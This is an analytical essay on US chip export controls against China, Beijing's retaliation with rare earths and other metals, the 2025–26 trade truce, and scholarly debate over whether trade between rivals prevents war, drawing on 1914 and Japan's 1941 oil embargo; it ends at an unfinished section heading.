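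Beijing's goal of chip self-sufficiency predates the controls, since its national chip fund dates from 2014. But the controls may well explain why Beijing acts with such urgency, because Huawei's loss of its foundry in 2020 showed that Washington could cut off supply. Huang could argue that China might have remained a willing customer without that threat, and that the controls therefore caused Beijing's refusals. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by ABC News, expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

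The claim that each lost sale goes to Huawei is also weak as long as chips are scarce in China, as it was in Sacks's version. Huawei does not depend on AI chips to pay for research, because much of its annual revenue of about $126 billion comes from phones and network equipment. Cambricon earns its money mainly from AI chips and would suffer more if Nvidia resumed selling in China on a large scale.

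His point about leverage also depends on timing. China still needs Nvidia's chips for training, so Washington can threaten to withhold them. But a chip keeps working for years after the sale, so stopping exports would affect only future supply, and large sales now would give Chinese companies a reserve to draw on. Sales preserve leverage best if they keep developers writing for CUDA without letting companies build up that reserve. Beijing's import limits happen to prevent a large reserve, but its support for CANN and FlagOS is meant to end the dependence on CUDA.

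Beijing's refusals also complicate the claim that US controls alone are weakening China's economic ties to Taiwan. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so 600,000 of these chips in mainland data centres would have made Chinese AI companies more dependent on Taiwanese factories. Washington had been ready to license such sales, but Beijing held them back.

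## Decoupling and Chinese retaliation

Washington and Beijing both keep AI chips out of China, but the two countries still traded about $415 billion of goods in 2025. Warnings about full decoupling apply to the chip controls only if the controls amount to full decoupling or are leading to it. *On Decoupling* (Bateman, 2020) compares the two countries' technologies to overlapping webs, which nobody can separate as simply as unplugging a cable.

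### Telling a full break from a partial one

To judge whether decoupling is full or partial, it helps to know how many goods the barriers cover, whether trade would return if governments removed them, which government imposed them, and whether trade passes through third countries instead.

| Test | Full decoupling | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | most goods, services and investment | the most powerful processors and the means of making advanced chips |
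| Reversibility | companies have moved factories and changed suppliers for good | Washington can change a licence rule in weeks, but China's new suppliers remain |
| Who acts | one or both governments, across most trade | Washington bans the best chips, and Beijing turns away many of the rest |
| Third countries | they join in, or carry little of the lost trade | allies joined in part, while other countries became routes for smuggled and rented chips |

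In *Interdependence Imperiled*, Tellis (2023) considers large-scale decoupling from China unlikely because the United States and its Asian partners gain too much from trade with it. He expects narrow diversification at most.

The chip controls are much narrower than decoupling, but they are harder to reverse than they look, because Huawei would keep the Chinese suppliers it has built up since 2019 even if the controls were lifted. Washington and Beijing also share responsibility for weakening trade ties. In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, Christensen (2023) defends trade with China as a force for peace, but he thinks Beijing has arguably done more than Washington to weaken it, starting with a campaign for home-grown technology around 2006.

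### How far the two economies have separated

Direct trade has shrunk quickly. China supplied 22% of US imports in 2017, 13% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, according to DHL figures reported by East and Partners (2026). Mexico News Daily's *One country is winning the US-China trade war* (2026) puts the share at 6.6% for the first two months of 2026. In 2025 the United States sold China $106 billion of goods and bought $308 billion, according to Opportimes' *Increase in the US trade deficit* (2026). Christensen puts total trade in 2022 at over $700 billion, so trade has fallen by roughly two-fifths, though he warns that American stimulus spending inflated the 2022 figure.

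Tariffs explain much more of this shift than chip controls do. Nvidia's processors hardly affect the figures, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and many never pass through the United States. NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* calls the shift a "selective decoupling" from China, because total US imports still grew 5.7% a year between 2017 and 2024. Trade shifted faster after the April 2025 tariffs than after those of 2018–19, which suggests that companies already had plans to leave China.

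The two governments disagree about how much trade remains. China recorded a surplus with the United States of $32.7 billion in October 2026 alone, according to The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) puts the American deficit with China at $32.3 billion for the entire second quarter. The periods differ, and the American figure includes services, in which the United States usually has a surplus. Tariffs also give importers a reason to understate the value of their goods. The American figures may therefore exaggerate the decoupling.

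Investment has declined too. Christensen reports that Chinese investment in the United States had largely stopped by 2023, and that American investment in China had fallen steeply since 2019. He attributes both declines to security reviews, Chinese limits on moving money abroad, China's pandemic closures and investors' fear of political trouble.

China as a whole is not becoming isolated. Its total exports were 35% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, and The Straits Times attributes much of the year's growth to the worldwide construction of AI data centres. Chinese chip exports more than doubled to $39.6 billion that month, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). The AI boom has thus increased China's technology trade even as Washington restricts exports of the best processors.

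### Trade through Vietnam and Mexico

The US trade deficit with China fell to about $202 billion in 2025, the smallest in more than two decades, while the deficits with Mexico and Vietnam rose to records (Bloomberg's *Trump’s Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low* (2026)). By the second quarter of 2026, the deficit with Vietnam was $61.2 billion, nearly twice the one with China. Christensen points out that China's exports to Vietnam and Mexico rose sharply as those countries sold more to the United States. Much of what Vietnam and Mexico sell contains Chinese parts.

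If a factory in Vietnam assembles a $1,000 laptop using $600 of Chinese parts, American statistics record a $1,000 import from Vietnam and nothing from China. But the factory could not finish the laptop if China stopped supplying the parts.

This hidden trade offsets only some of the decline in American dependence on China. According to NBER, China's share of US imports fell by 13 percentage points between 2017 and 2025, while Vietnam and Mexico each gained a little over 3. If 60% of the value of those extra goods came from China, as with the laptop, they would offset nearly 4 of the 13 points. Goods from other countries also contain Chinese parts, so the true figure could be higher.

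The value of trade is also a poor guide to how much buyers depend on a part or material that has no ready substitute. China's rare-earth exports in October 2026 were worth $82 million, about 1/480 of the value of its chip exports, but a shortage of these metals had stopped car factories the year before.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces nearly all the world's new gallium and much of its germanium. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use mainly in strong magnets. China restricts exports of these materials through licences and bans, much as the US restricts chip exports.

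| Material | Main uses | Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium | radar and power chips, optical fibre, infrared lenses | licences since August 2023, US ban since December 2024 | US ban suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Antimony and superhard materials | ammunition, flame retardants, cutting tools | US ban since December 2024 | US ban suspended to 27 January 2027 |
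| Graphite | batteries | licences since December 2023, stricter checks for the US a year later | stricter checks suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | magnets that keep working at high temperatures | licences since April 2025 | in force |
| Five more rare earths, some industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology | lasers, cutting tools, batteries | licences announced in October 2025 | suspended to 10 January 2027 |

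China has suspended only part of its controls on exports to the United States. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes the suspended clause as refusing exports to the United States "in principle", and exporters of gallium and germanium still need the licences that Beijing introduced in 2023. China also still bans all exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The truce has therefore helped American car makers more than arms makers, which need gallium for radar.

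The rare-earth licences did the most visible damage. They disrupted supplies and threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. A car contains only small amounts of rare earths, but its motors do not work without them, and building a refinery outside China takes years.

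Some buyers got around China's export bans, as others had got around the US chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped after China banned sales of the metal to the United States, and that some of it appeared to come from China. A buyer who needs a few tonnes can find an intermediary more easily than a car maker that needs magnets every day.

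### Measure and response since 2022

China's early responses to the chip controls were slow and narrow. From late 2023 Beijing usually answered within days.

| US measure | Main Chinese response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | limits on buying Micron's memory chips, then licences for gallium and germanium | 7 to 9 months |
| 17 October 2023: the limits that caught the A800 and H800 | licences for graphite | 3 days |
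| 2 December 2024: limits on high-bandwidth memory, 140 organisations added to the Entity List | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 day |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most imports | licences for seven rare earths, ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| 16 November 2026: limits on rented computing | protests and a threat of countermeasures | 1 day |

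Timing alone cannot prove what caused each Chinese measure. Christensen treats the gallium and germanium licences as retaliation for the October 2022 rule, but Beijing announced them three days after the Dutch government published its own limits on lithography machines, which may have been the immediate trigger. Ganglani presents the rare-earth licences of April 2025 as retaliation for the chip controls, but they came two days after Trump announced his tariffs, which are the more likely cause. If so, China imposed the measure that hurt foreign factories most in response to a general trade barrier rather than a limit on chips.

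The affiliates rule, an export control, led to the most serious escalation. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. If one listed company owned 30% of a Shanghai firm and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the firm because their combined stake was 55%, even if BIS had never heard of it. The rule immediately affected many ordinary Chinese businesses.

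China retaliated in October 2025 with export rules that copied American methods. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing also planned to review exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm and below case by case, close to the threshold for American controls. These rules could have affected TSMC and ASML as well as American companies. The two governments reached a truce before the 0.1% rule took effect.

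### The truce and the three summits

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to Ganglani, Trump lowered tariffs, while Beijing promised to buy soybeans again, act against fentanyl ingredients and pause its rare-earth controls. Washington also suspended the affiliates rule, an export control, to protect the supply of minerals.

China's side of the truce covers much more than metals. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China has suspended a 24% tariff on American goods, port fees for ships linked to the United States, and penalties on 27 American organisations. A 10% tariff remains. Despite the suspension, exporters must still apply for licences to sell dual-use goods to 16 of those organisations (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

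Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) credits the first two meetings with new bodies for trade and investment, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The new Board of Trade first met on 13 November. The governments have proposed but not finalised $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts. Disputes over AI chips remain unresolved. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the meetings.

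The pauses in the affiliates rule and in China's October 2025 controls both end on 10 January, so each government can threaten to bring back its own measure if the other does. American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and Beijing has warned that it may adjust its own tariffs if Washington replaces them under another law.

Washington tested the truce when it announced the rule on rented computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November, eight days after the announcement, the ministry extended the suspension of its metals ban. In July, Beijing had also responded only with words when American lawmakers moved to put three chip bills into the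 defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Beijing may still retaliate, but so far it has been unwilling to give up the truce over chips.

### Whether any response was military

All the Chinese responses in the table are economic. China held large military exercises around Taiwan every year from 2022 to 2025, but Beijing linked them to Taiwanese leaders' speeches and travels, foreign visits and American support for the island. Resentment over the chip rules could have contributed without officials mentioning it, though the dates of the exercises do not match those of the rules.

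Four years without a war are very weak evidence that the controls are safe. Suppose the chance of war was 1% a year before the controls and they doubled it to 2%. The chance of four peaceful years would then fall only slightly:

0.99⁴ ≈ 96% and 0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

Whether the risk of war is assumed to be 1% or 2% a year, an observer would almost always see peace. Even at 10% a year, four years would pass without war about two times in three. If the 1% and 2% assumptions seemed equally likely at the start, it would take about 227 years of peace to make the 1% assumption ten times as likely as the other.

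China's past responses are somewhat more informative than the absence of war. Beijing repeatedly answered its grievances with economic measures, which won it concessions in 2025. A government that can retaliate effectively by economic means has less need to use force. China's leverage could weaken if the United States found other sources of rare earths, which both Democrats and Republicans want. And because the two economies have never fully decoupled, there is no direct evidence of what China would do if they did.

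### Decoupling as a threat held in reserve

Eyck Freymann and Hugo Bromley, two scholars of economic strategy, think the United States should keep most trade with China going but prepare to end it if China attacks Taiwan. In an essay republished by WWSG, a speakers' agency, they argue that a threat to cut off all trade at once would not be believable, because stock markets would plummet and the global financial system could collapse. Other countries would look for ways around the sanctions, while China could live for months or even years on its stockpiles and has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves. Xi might therefore expect Washington to back down.

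Their alternative, which they call "avalanche decoupling", would work slowly:

1. The United States would start now to end its dependence on China for critical goods such as drones and the active ingredients of medicines.
2. If China attacked, Congress would end normal tariff treatment for Chinese goods and set tariffs to rise automatically, faster for products that other countries could easily replace.
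3. Companies would see the schedule and start moving their factories out of China. Having paid for new ones, they would lobby against lifting the tariffs.
4. A new international board would give dollar support to member countries and check whether Chinese goods were reaching America through them. Members could go on trading with China themselves.

The threat is aimed at China's export industry, which employs nearly 100 million people and provides almost a sixth of the country's output. Freymann and Bromley calculate that the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia account for 40% of world demand and China for 15%, so China could not easily replace those customers.

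A threat like this loses its force if Washington carries it out in peacetime. The deterrent is the difference between what China would lose by attacking and what it would lose anyway. If losing the American market would cost China 100 units, and tariffs have already cost it 60, an attack puts only the other 40 at risk. Freymann and Bromley accept this logic for most goods, and call decoupling in those goods before a crisis "strategically unwise".

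The threat is already weaker because the United States buys less from China. American purchases were 45% lower in early 2026 than a year earlier, though this overstates the fall because importers had stocked up in early 2025 to avoid tariffs. China's surplus with the United States still equalled about 8% of its total exports in October 2026, and China could also lose sales of the parts it supplies for Vietnamese and Mexican goods. Its sales to American allies are largely intact, so the plan would depend more on those allies now than it would have in 2017.

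The slow timetable is the plan's main weakness. It makes the threat easier for Washington to carry out and so more credible, but a leader who expected to take Taiwan in weeks might accept losses spread over ten years, or hope that a later Congress would stop the tariffs. The plan also relies on customs officers to recognise Chinese goods that arrive through other countries, which they already find difficult.

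Washington cannot punish a Chinese attack by withholding Blackwell processors that it already refuses to sell. Dutch law allows ASML to service its machines in Chinese factories, so Washington could still threaten to stop that servicing. The MATCH Act as first introduced would have ended it in peacetime, which would have slowed Chinese chipmaking but left Washington with less to threaten later.

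## Whether trade between rivals prevents war

Freymann and Bromley's plan would deter China only if the fear of losing trade can keep a government from going to war. Scholars have argued about this since the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu wrote that trade naturally leads to peace because it makes nations depend on each other. Three competing theories now support different policies on chip controls.

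### Three theories and a worked example

In international relations, liberal theory holds that trade prevents war by making it too costly, since a government that attacks a trading partner loses a customer and a supplier. Realist theory holds that dependence creates quarrels and makes a country vulnerable. If a country relies on a rival for oil or chips, the rival can threaten to withhold them, and the country may use force to secure its supply. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in the journal International Security, finds considerable evidence for both theories.

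In *When Trade Leads to War* (2022), Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that dependence on trade makes a state cautious as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they come to expect a cut-off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and the same dependence becomes a reason to fight.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that trade is worth 100 to a country, that being cut off would cost it 100, and that its leaders value a war at −20. War is bad, but it could be better than a cut-off because the country might seize some of what it needs. If p is the chance that trade continues, then:

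value of peace = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

At p = 0.9, peace is worth 80 and war makes no sense. At p = 0.4, peace is worth −20, the same as war, and at any lower p war looks better. The next table uses different assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of trade | Loss if cut off | Value of war | War looks better when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 100 | −20 | 0.40 |
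| Twice as much trade at stake | 200 | 200 | −20 | 0.45 |
| Substitutes halve the loss | 100 | 50 | −20 | 0.20 |
| A more destructive war | 100 | 100 | −80 | 0.10 |
| Substitutes and a more destructive war | 100 | 50 | −80 | never |

Doubling trade makes peace more attractive when leaders expect trade to continue, as liberals say. But it also makes a cut-off worse, as realists say, so leaders choose war at a slightly higher p. If they have substitutes, or if war would be more destructive, p has to fall further before they choose war. In the last row, war would not be worthwhile even if a cut-off were certain.

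Copeland tested his theory on 40 episodes of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, summarise his results. Economic ties mattered in about 30 of the episodes. Copeland's theory fitted almost all of those, while realist theory fitted about a third and liberal theory about a tenth.

Morelli and Sonno object that this method is unfair to liberal theory. Suppose 100 serious disputes arise between trading partners, and leaders settle 90 of them because they fear losing trade. Someone who studies only the ten that became conflicts will conclude that trade never prevents conflict. Copeland also has no direct measure of what leaders expected, so he infers it from documents, and a historian who already knows that a war followed may easily find pessimism in them.

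### What the statistics show

Statistical studies avoid the first problem by including peaceful years. They typically treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation and test whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarised disputes. These disputes range from a threatening display of force to a full war, and most of those studied are far smaller than a war between the United States and China would be.

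The best-known support for liberal theory comes from John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *Causes of Peace* (2001), which uses data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They report that two countries that depend heavily on trade with each other are 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a dispute in a given year. If the typical risk were 1% a year, the risk for such a pair would be 0.57%.

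Peace may cause trade rather than the reverse, since companies avoid countries that might soon be at war. To address this, Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade between two countries helped predict disputes between them after accounting for their earlier disputes. It did, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. They also cite an estimate that a dispute reduces trade by only about 8%, though they do not consider that decisive.

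Other researchers found that the benefit of trade disappeared once they controlled for the number of years since two countries' last dispute. Oneal and Russett reply that this control hides part of trade's effect. If trade has kept two countries at peace for 30 years, controlling for those years removes most of trade's measured effect. Their reply is reasonable, but the data alone cannot show how much trade contributed to the long peace between such countries.

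Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She studied 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, including 270 disputes. Low to moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, but with only 14 wars, about one per thousand observations, she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

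The two studies also define dependence differently. Oneal and Russett divide a pair's trade by each country's total output, while Barbieri divides it by each country's total trade. If two countries each have an output of 1,000 and foreign trade of 100, half of it with each other, their dependence is 5% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Poor neighbours that trade little with anyone can therefore look highly dependent in Barbieri's data, and neighbours have more disputes. She controlled for shared borders, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

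On the first measure, the United States and China no longer depend much on each other. Their goods trade in 2025 was $415 billion, or about 1.4% of American output if that output was roughly $30 trillion. That share understates dependence on goods that are hard to replace, such as rare earths.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, doubt that the fear of losing trade often prevents disputes. They argue that economic ties help governments show how serious they are without fighting. Suppose a government threatens force over an island, and frightened investors withdraw their money. A government that was bluffing would back down, so one that persists shows its rival that it values the island more than the lost investment. The rival can then make concessions before fighting starts. In their data, ties between capital markets contributed to peace independently of trade.

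If this argument is right, the collapse of investment between the United States and China may matter more than the fall in trade. Chip controls were not among the main causes of that collapse. But the argument applies less well to Taiwan. Both governments have already made clear that they care a great deal about it, and better information about their resolve would not by itself give them a compromise that both could accept.

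### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

A country that trades heavily with a rival has more to lose from fighting it than a country that can easily buy and sell elsewhere. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, therefore separate trade between two countries from each country's trade with the rest of the world. They studied militarised disputes from 1950 to 2000, using almost 224,000 yearly observations in their main test. Trade between two countries made disputes between them less likely, while openness to the rest of the world made them more likely.

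To show the size of the two effects, Martin and colleagues estimated the risk of a dispute in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, then recalculated it with trade at its 1970 level.

| Trade assumed for 2000 | Estimated risk of a dispute that year |
|---|---|
| Actual trade | 4.46% |
| Trade within the pair back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
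| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation had therefore raised the risk for close neighbours by about a fifth. Beyond 2,000 kilometres the effects were extremely small.

This suggests that China's recent trade has moved in a dangerous direction, because its sales to the United States have fallen while its total exports have grown. But the United States and China are so far apart geographically that the estimated effect for them is close to zero. The finding is more relevant to China and Taiwan, which are close neighbours and still trade heavily.

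The evidence on trade between two countries is also less firm than the evidence on their trade with others. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the benefit of trading with each other disappeared. It returned when they used outside influences on trade, such as European tariff preferences for poor countries, to separate cause from effect. That test left out the United States, Japan and other rich countries that had granted such preferences.

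Morelli and Sonno repeated part of the study with a single measure, the share of their imports that two countries buy from each other, and again found fewer disputes where that share was higher. But a research brief from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free trade, reports that openness to the whole world also promotes peace, especially between distant countries. The evidence that trade within a pair reduces disputes is therefore better than the evidence that trade with others increases them. The analysis in *The Trading Peace*, an online course text, gave mixed results, and trade became significant only after several versions of the model.

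### A model of the United States and China

Two of the same economists have since applied this reasoning to the United States and China. In the model of Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, a dispute ends in war when negotiations fail:

1. A dispute breaks out for reasons outside the model.
2. Each leader knows privately how much a war would hurt their own country.
3. The leader who admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both have a reason to understate it.
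4. If both understate it too much, they find no agreement and go to war. This is less likely when war would be very costly for the two countries together.

In this model, the American cost of a war with China peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Trade between countries accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from the destruction a conventional war would cause, which Mayer and colleagues assumed would cut output by 13%. So even if trade ended completely, most of the economic reason to avoid war would remain, and a nuclear war would be far worse than the one they modelled.

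In one model, raising the cost of importing Chinese goods into the United States by 25% cut those imports to about a third of their previous level and lowered the chance of settling a dispute peacefully by about 3 percentage points. If a dispute serious enough to threaten war arose once every ten years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of war, a large increase for a war between nuclear powers.

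The 3 points depend on an assumption nobody can check about how likely the two governments are to settle a dispute. Mayer and colleagues had no data on this, so they set the chance at 100% for 2018 and then tried lower values. At 100%, reducing trade mainly makes war more likely, and the best tariff increase is 8%, compared with the 13% that would be best for the American economy in peacetime. If the chance of a settlement is 70% or less, a modest reduction in trade can help the United States, because war is much more likely and the reduction would make it less damaging.

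In this model, broad tariffs raise the risk of war, but chip controls would have little effect because AI chips are a small part of US-China trade. The controls could still raise the risk if chips are much harder to replace than their price suggests, or if Beijing sees the controls as the start of a general trade cut-off.

### Shared production in East Asia

Christensen argues that how countries trade also matters. Factories across East Asia make parts for one another's products, so a war would stop production on both sides. He considers this a major reason there had been no war between East Asian states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. In 1993, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg had called the region "ripe for rivalry", partly because its economies had so few ties. China was rising fast, several countries claimed the same islands, and old hatreds remained. Cross-border production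 then grew quickly, and the expected wars did not happen.

Christensen admits that nobody can prove why a war did not happen, so he also points to cases where dependence seems to have restrained Beijing. China has punished Taiwan by refusing its fruit and soft drinks but still buys its electronics, which Chinese factories need and which make up most of Taiwan's exports to the mainland. As of 2023, China had also not sold Russia large numbers of weapons for its war in Ukraine, although it had good reasons to want Russia to win. Christensen attributes this restraint to the threat of Western sanctions.

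These examples show that dependence can limit economic punishment and arms sales. They are weaker evidence about war, since a government that protects its factories in an ordinary dispute may still sacrifice them for something it values more. Friedberg's forecast may also have failed for other reasons. The United States kept troops and alliances in the region throughout, and Christensen regards military deterrence as necessary. The long peace also began before the shared production that Christensen credits for it, since China joined the World Trade Organization only in 2001. In 2025, Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border despite their trade, though far fewer people died than in a major war.

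Christensen's argument about threats is more convincing. Like Freymann and Bromley, he warns that a threat to cut off trade loses its force if the cut-off will come anyway. He describes the chip controls as "brute force", a term from the strategist Thomas Schelling, because Washington imposed them to keep China weaker and would not lift them in return for better behaviour. He accepts such measures only on a small scale, so that most of China's trade still depends on how it behaves.

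### Salter's case for trading less

In *Trade less, raid less* (2022), the economist Alexander Salter draws the opposite lesson. He argues that states have often fought to protect their commerce, so the United States would have fewer reasons to fight China if it did less business in Asia. He builds on a warning by Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, that China could dominate Asia and shut American companies out of a region with 40% of the world's output. Salter proposes moving trade elsewhere in advance by raising tariffs on China on a published schedule over several years and lowering tariffs on friendly countries.

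The plan's gradual schedule is a strength, since a slow and predictable change gives China less reason to panic than a sudden cut-off. Salter admits that his plan would make Americans poorer.

Salter's plan removes an American motive for war, but most fears of war concern a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan on national grounds and would keep that claim even if it lost all its American customers. Without those customers, it would have less to lose by attacking. If the United States did little business in Asia, it might also seem less willing to defend Taiwan, which could encourage an attack. The plan could therefore keep the United States out of a war while making one more likely to start.

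His argument is stronger where trade itself causes the dispute. If Washington might one day use force to keep access to a critical material, a second supplier would remove that reason to fight. Reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths would do this at a much lower cost than leaving the Chinese market.

### Europe in 1914

Salter cites the First World War as proof that trade does not guarantee peace. The war is hard to explain with the liberal theory that trade discourages war, because world trade had grown for decades and Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. Both countries lost far more in the war than their trade.

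The First World War shows that trade does not make war impossible, but trade may still make war less likely. If trade reduced the risk by 43%, as Oneal and Russett estimate for disputes, countries that trade heavily would still fight sometimes. Salter's argument depends on Europe having been safer with less trade, and the events of 1914 do not show that either.

The war also started between two countries that had recently reduced their trade with each other. Austria-Hungary bought most of Serbia's exports until 1906, when it closed its border to Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other customers, including Germany, and came to depend much less on Austria. Martin and colleagues consider this pattern dangerous, because the two countries traded less with each other and more with everyone else. But the lost trade at most removed one restraint on Austria-Hungary,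 which attacked because it blamed Serbia for the murder of the heir to its throne and feared Serbian nationalism among its own Slavs.

Copeland's theory partly explains the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders were pessimistic about the future, as the theory predicts, but their most pressing fear that summer was the growth of Russia's army and railways. A state can conclude that its position will worsen even while its trade is flourishing. Many leaders also expected a short war, which made the loss of trade look bearable. For the same reason, trade would do less to deter a Chinese leader who expected to take Taiwan in a few weeks.

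### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 fits Copeland's theory much better. In the Bloomberg interview *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland describes Japan in the 1920s as a moderate power that traded widely and signed arms control agreements. In 1930 the United States sharply raised its tariffs. Copeland says this made Japan lose two-thirds of its trade within 18 months, though the Great Depression was shrinking trade everywhere and must explain much of the loss. In September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to conquer the region without the cabinet's approval, so it is not a clear case of a government responding to what it expected from trade.

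By 1941 Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which opposed that war and had begun to restrict exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, close to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Japan could still apply for licences to buy oil, but American officials did not release the money to pay for it, so within weeks the freeze had become a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined it.

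Japan's stocks would last less than two years. Suppose that they would have covered 24 months of peace or 18 months of war. After six months of waiting, three-quarters of the oil would be left, enough for only 13.5 months of war:

18 × (1 − 6 ÷ 24) = 13.5

Each month spent on diplomacy made a later war harder for Japan to fight. Japan had tried to make oil from coal but, unlike Germany, had not managed to produce a useful amount. Copeland told Bloomberg he estimates that the embargo was causing Japan to decline by about 20% a year.

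He also places Japanese leaders' confidence that trade would continue on a scale from 0% to 100%. In April 1941 it was somewhere in the middle. By November, after they had offered major concessions without getting the oil back, it was close to zero. Washington insisted that Japan withdraw from China, which the Japanese army refused to do. On 1 December the Japanese government made its final decision to go to war. Within a week its forces began the campaign to take the resources of South-East Asia and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

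The embargo clearly influenced when and where Japan attacked, but it is harder to say that it caused the underlying conflict. Japan was already at war in China and could probably have regained its oil by withdrawing. Its leaders considered withdrawal worse than fighting the United States, which they knew was much stronger, and the embargo limited how long they could put off the choice.

Copeland argues that Washington should have kept Japan's hopes of trade alive, but part of his own account complicates this. He told Bloomberg that Roosevelt cut off several near-agreements because he wanted Japan to turn south instead of attacking the Soviet Union, which was already fighting Germany. This reading of Roosevelt's motives is contested, but if it is right, restoring Japan's oil supply might have kept it at peace with the United States while helping it fight the Soviet Union.

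### Japan's oil and China's chips

The chip controls and the oil embargo both deny a rival something important to its future power, as critics who liken them point out. The table compares the two policies on four features that made the embargo dangerous.

| | Japan's oil in 1941 | China's AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | stocks shrank every day and would last less than two years | installed chips keep working for years |
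| Substitutes | too little synthetic oil | weaker Chinese chips, smuggled chips and limited rented computing |
| What conquest would yield | oilfields that produced more than Japan used | factories that depend on foreign machines, parts and software |
| War already under way | yes, in China since 1937 | no |

The most important difference is urgency. Japan's ships and aircraft would eventually have stopped without oil, whereas China's army, factories and power stations keep running without new Nvidia chips, even though its laboratories train smaller models and serve fewer users. The shortage can become more serious over the years as American laboratories add chips much faster, but it doesn't force Beijing to decide by a particular month whether to go to war.

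Substitutes make a further delay bearable. In the worked example, they reduce the loss from a cut-off, which lowers the level of p at which war looks attractive. Beijing seems to consider the loss tolerable, since it kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Japan is very unlikely to have left American oil in tankers offshore to encourage its synthetic fuel industry.

An invader can also repair a damaged oil well more easily than it can run an advanced chip factory without foreign suppliers. This difference affects only the economic motive for an attack. Japan wanted the Dutch East Indies mainly for their resources, but Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island had chip factories.

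Even Copeland does not treat the present controls as a repeat of 1941. He wrote in August 2022 that Washington could withhold advanced chipmaking machines if it assured Beijing that China would keep receiving chips from Taiwan. Three years later, after the United States had restricted many of those chips too, he told Bloomberg that he favoured continued limits on the most advanced technology. He worries much more about a general break in trade, which could shrink China's economy by 15% to 17%, according to an estimate he cites.

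The comparison with Japan is most useful as a warning about where the controls might lead. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, use the Second World War to argue that a weaker state may prefer war, even while it is rising, if a stronger state limits its economic growth. Christensen notes that many Chinese already see the chip controls as a limit on China's growth, because cars, phone networks and much of the future economy will need advanced chips. Washington has also widened the controls several times, so a promise to keep them narrow is hard to believe.

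But frequent changes in American policy need not push China towards war. Copeland told Bloomberg that a state which thinks its chances of keeping its trade are about even will usually hedge by waiting, finding other partners and bargaining. Japan had run out of such options by November 1941, but China has used similar ones since 2022. It has stockpiled foreign memory chips, paid for its own factories, sold more to other countries and used rare earths to win a truce.

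## Whether losing Taiwan's chips makes China likelier to attack

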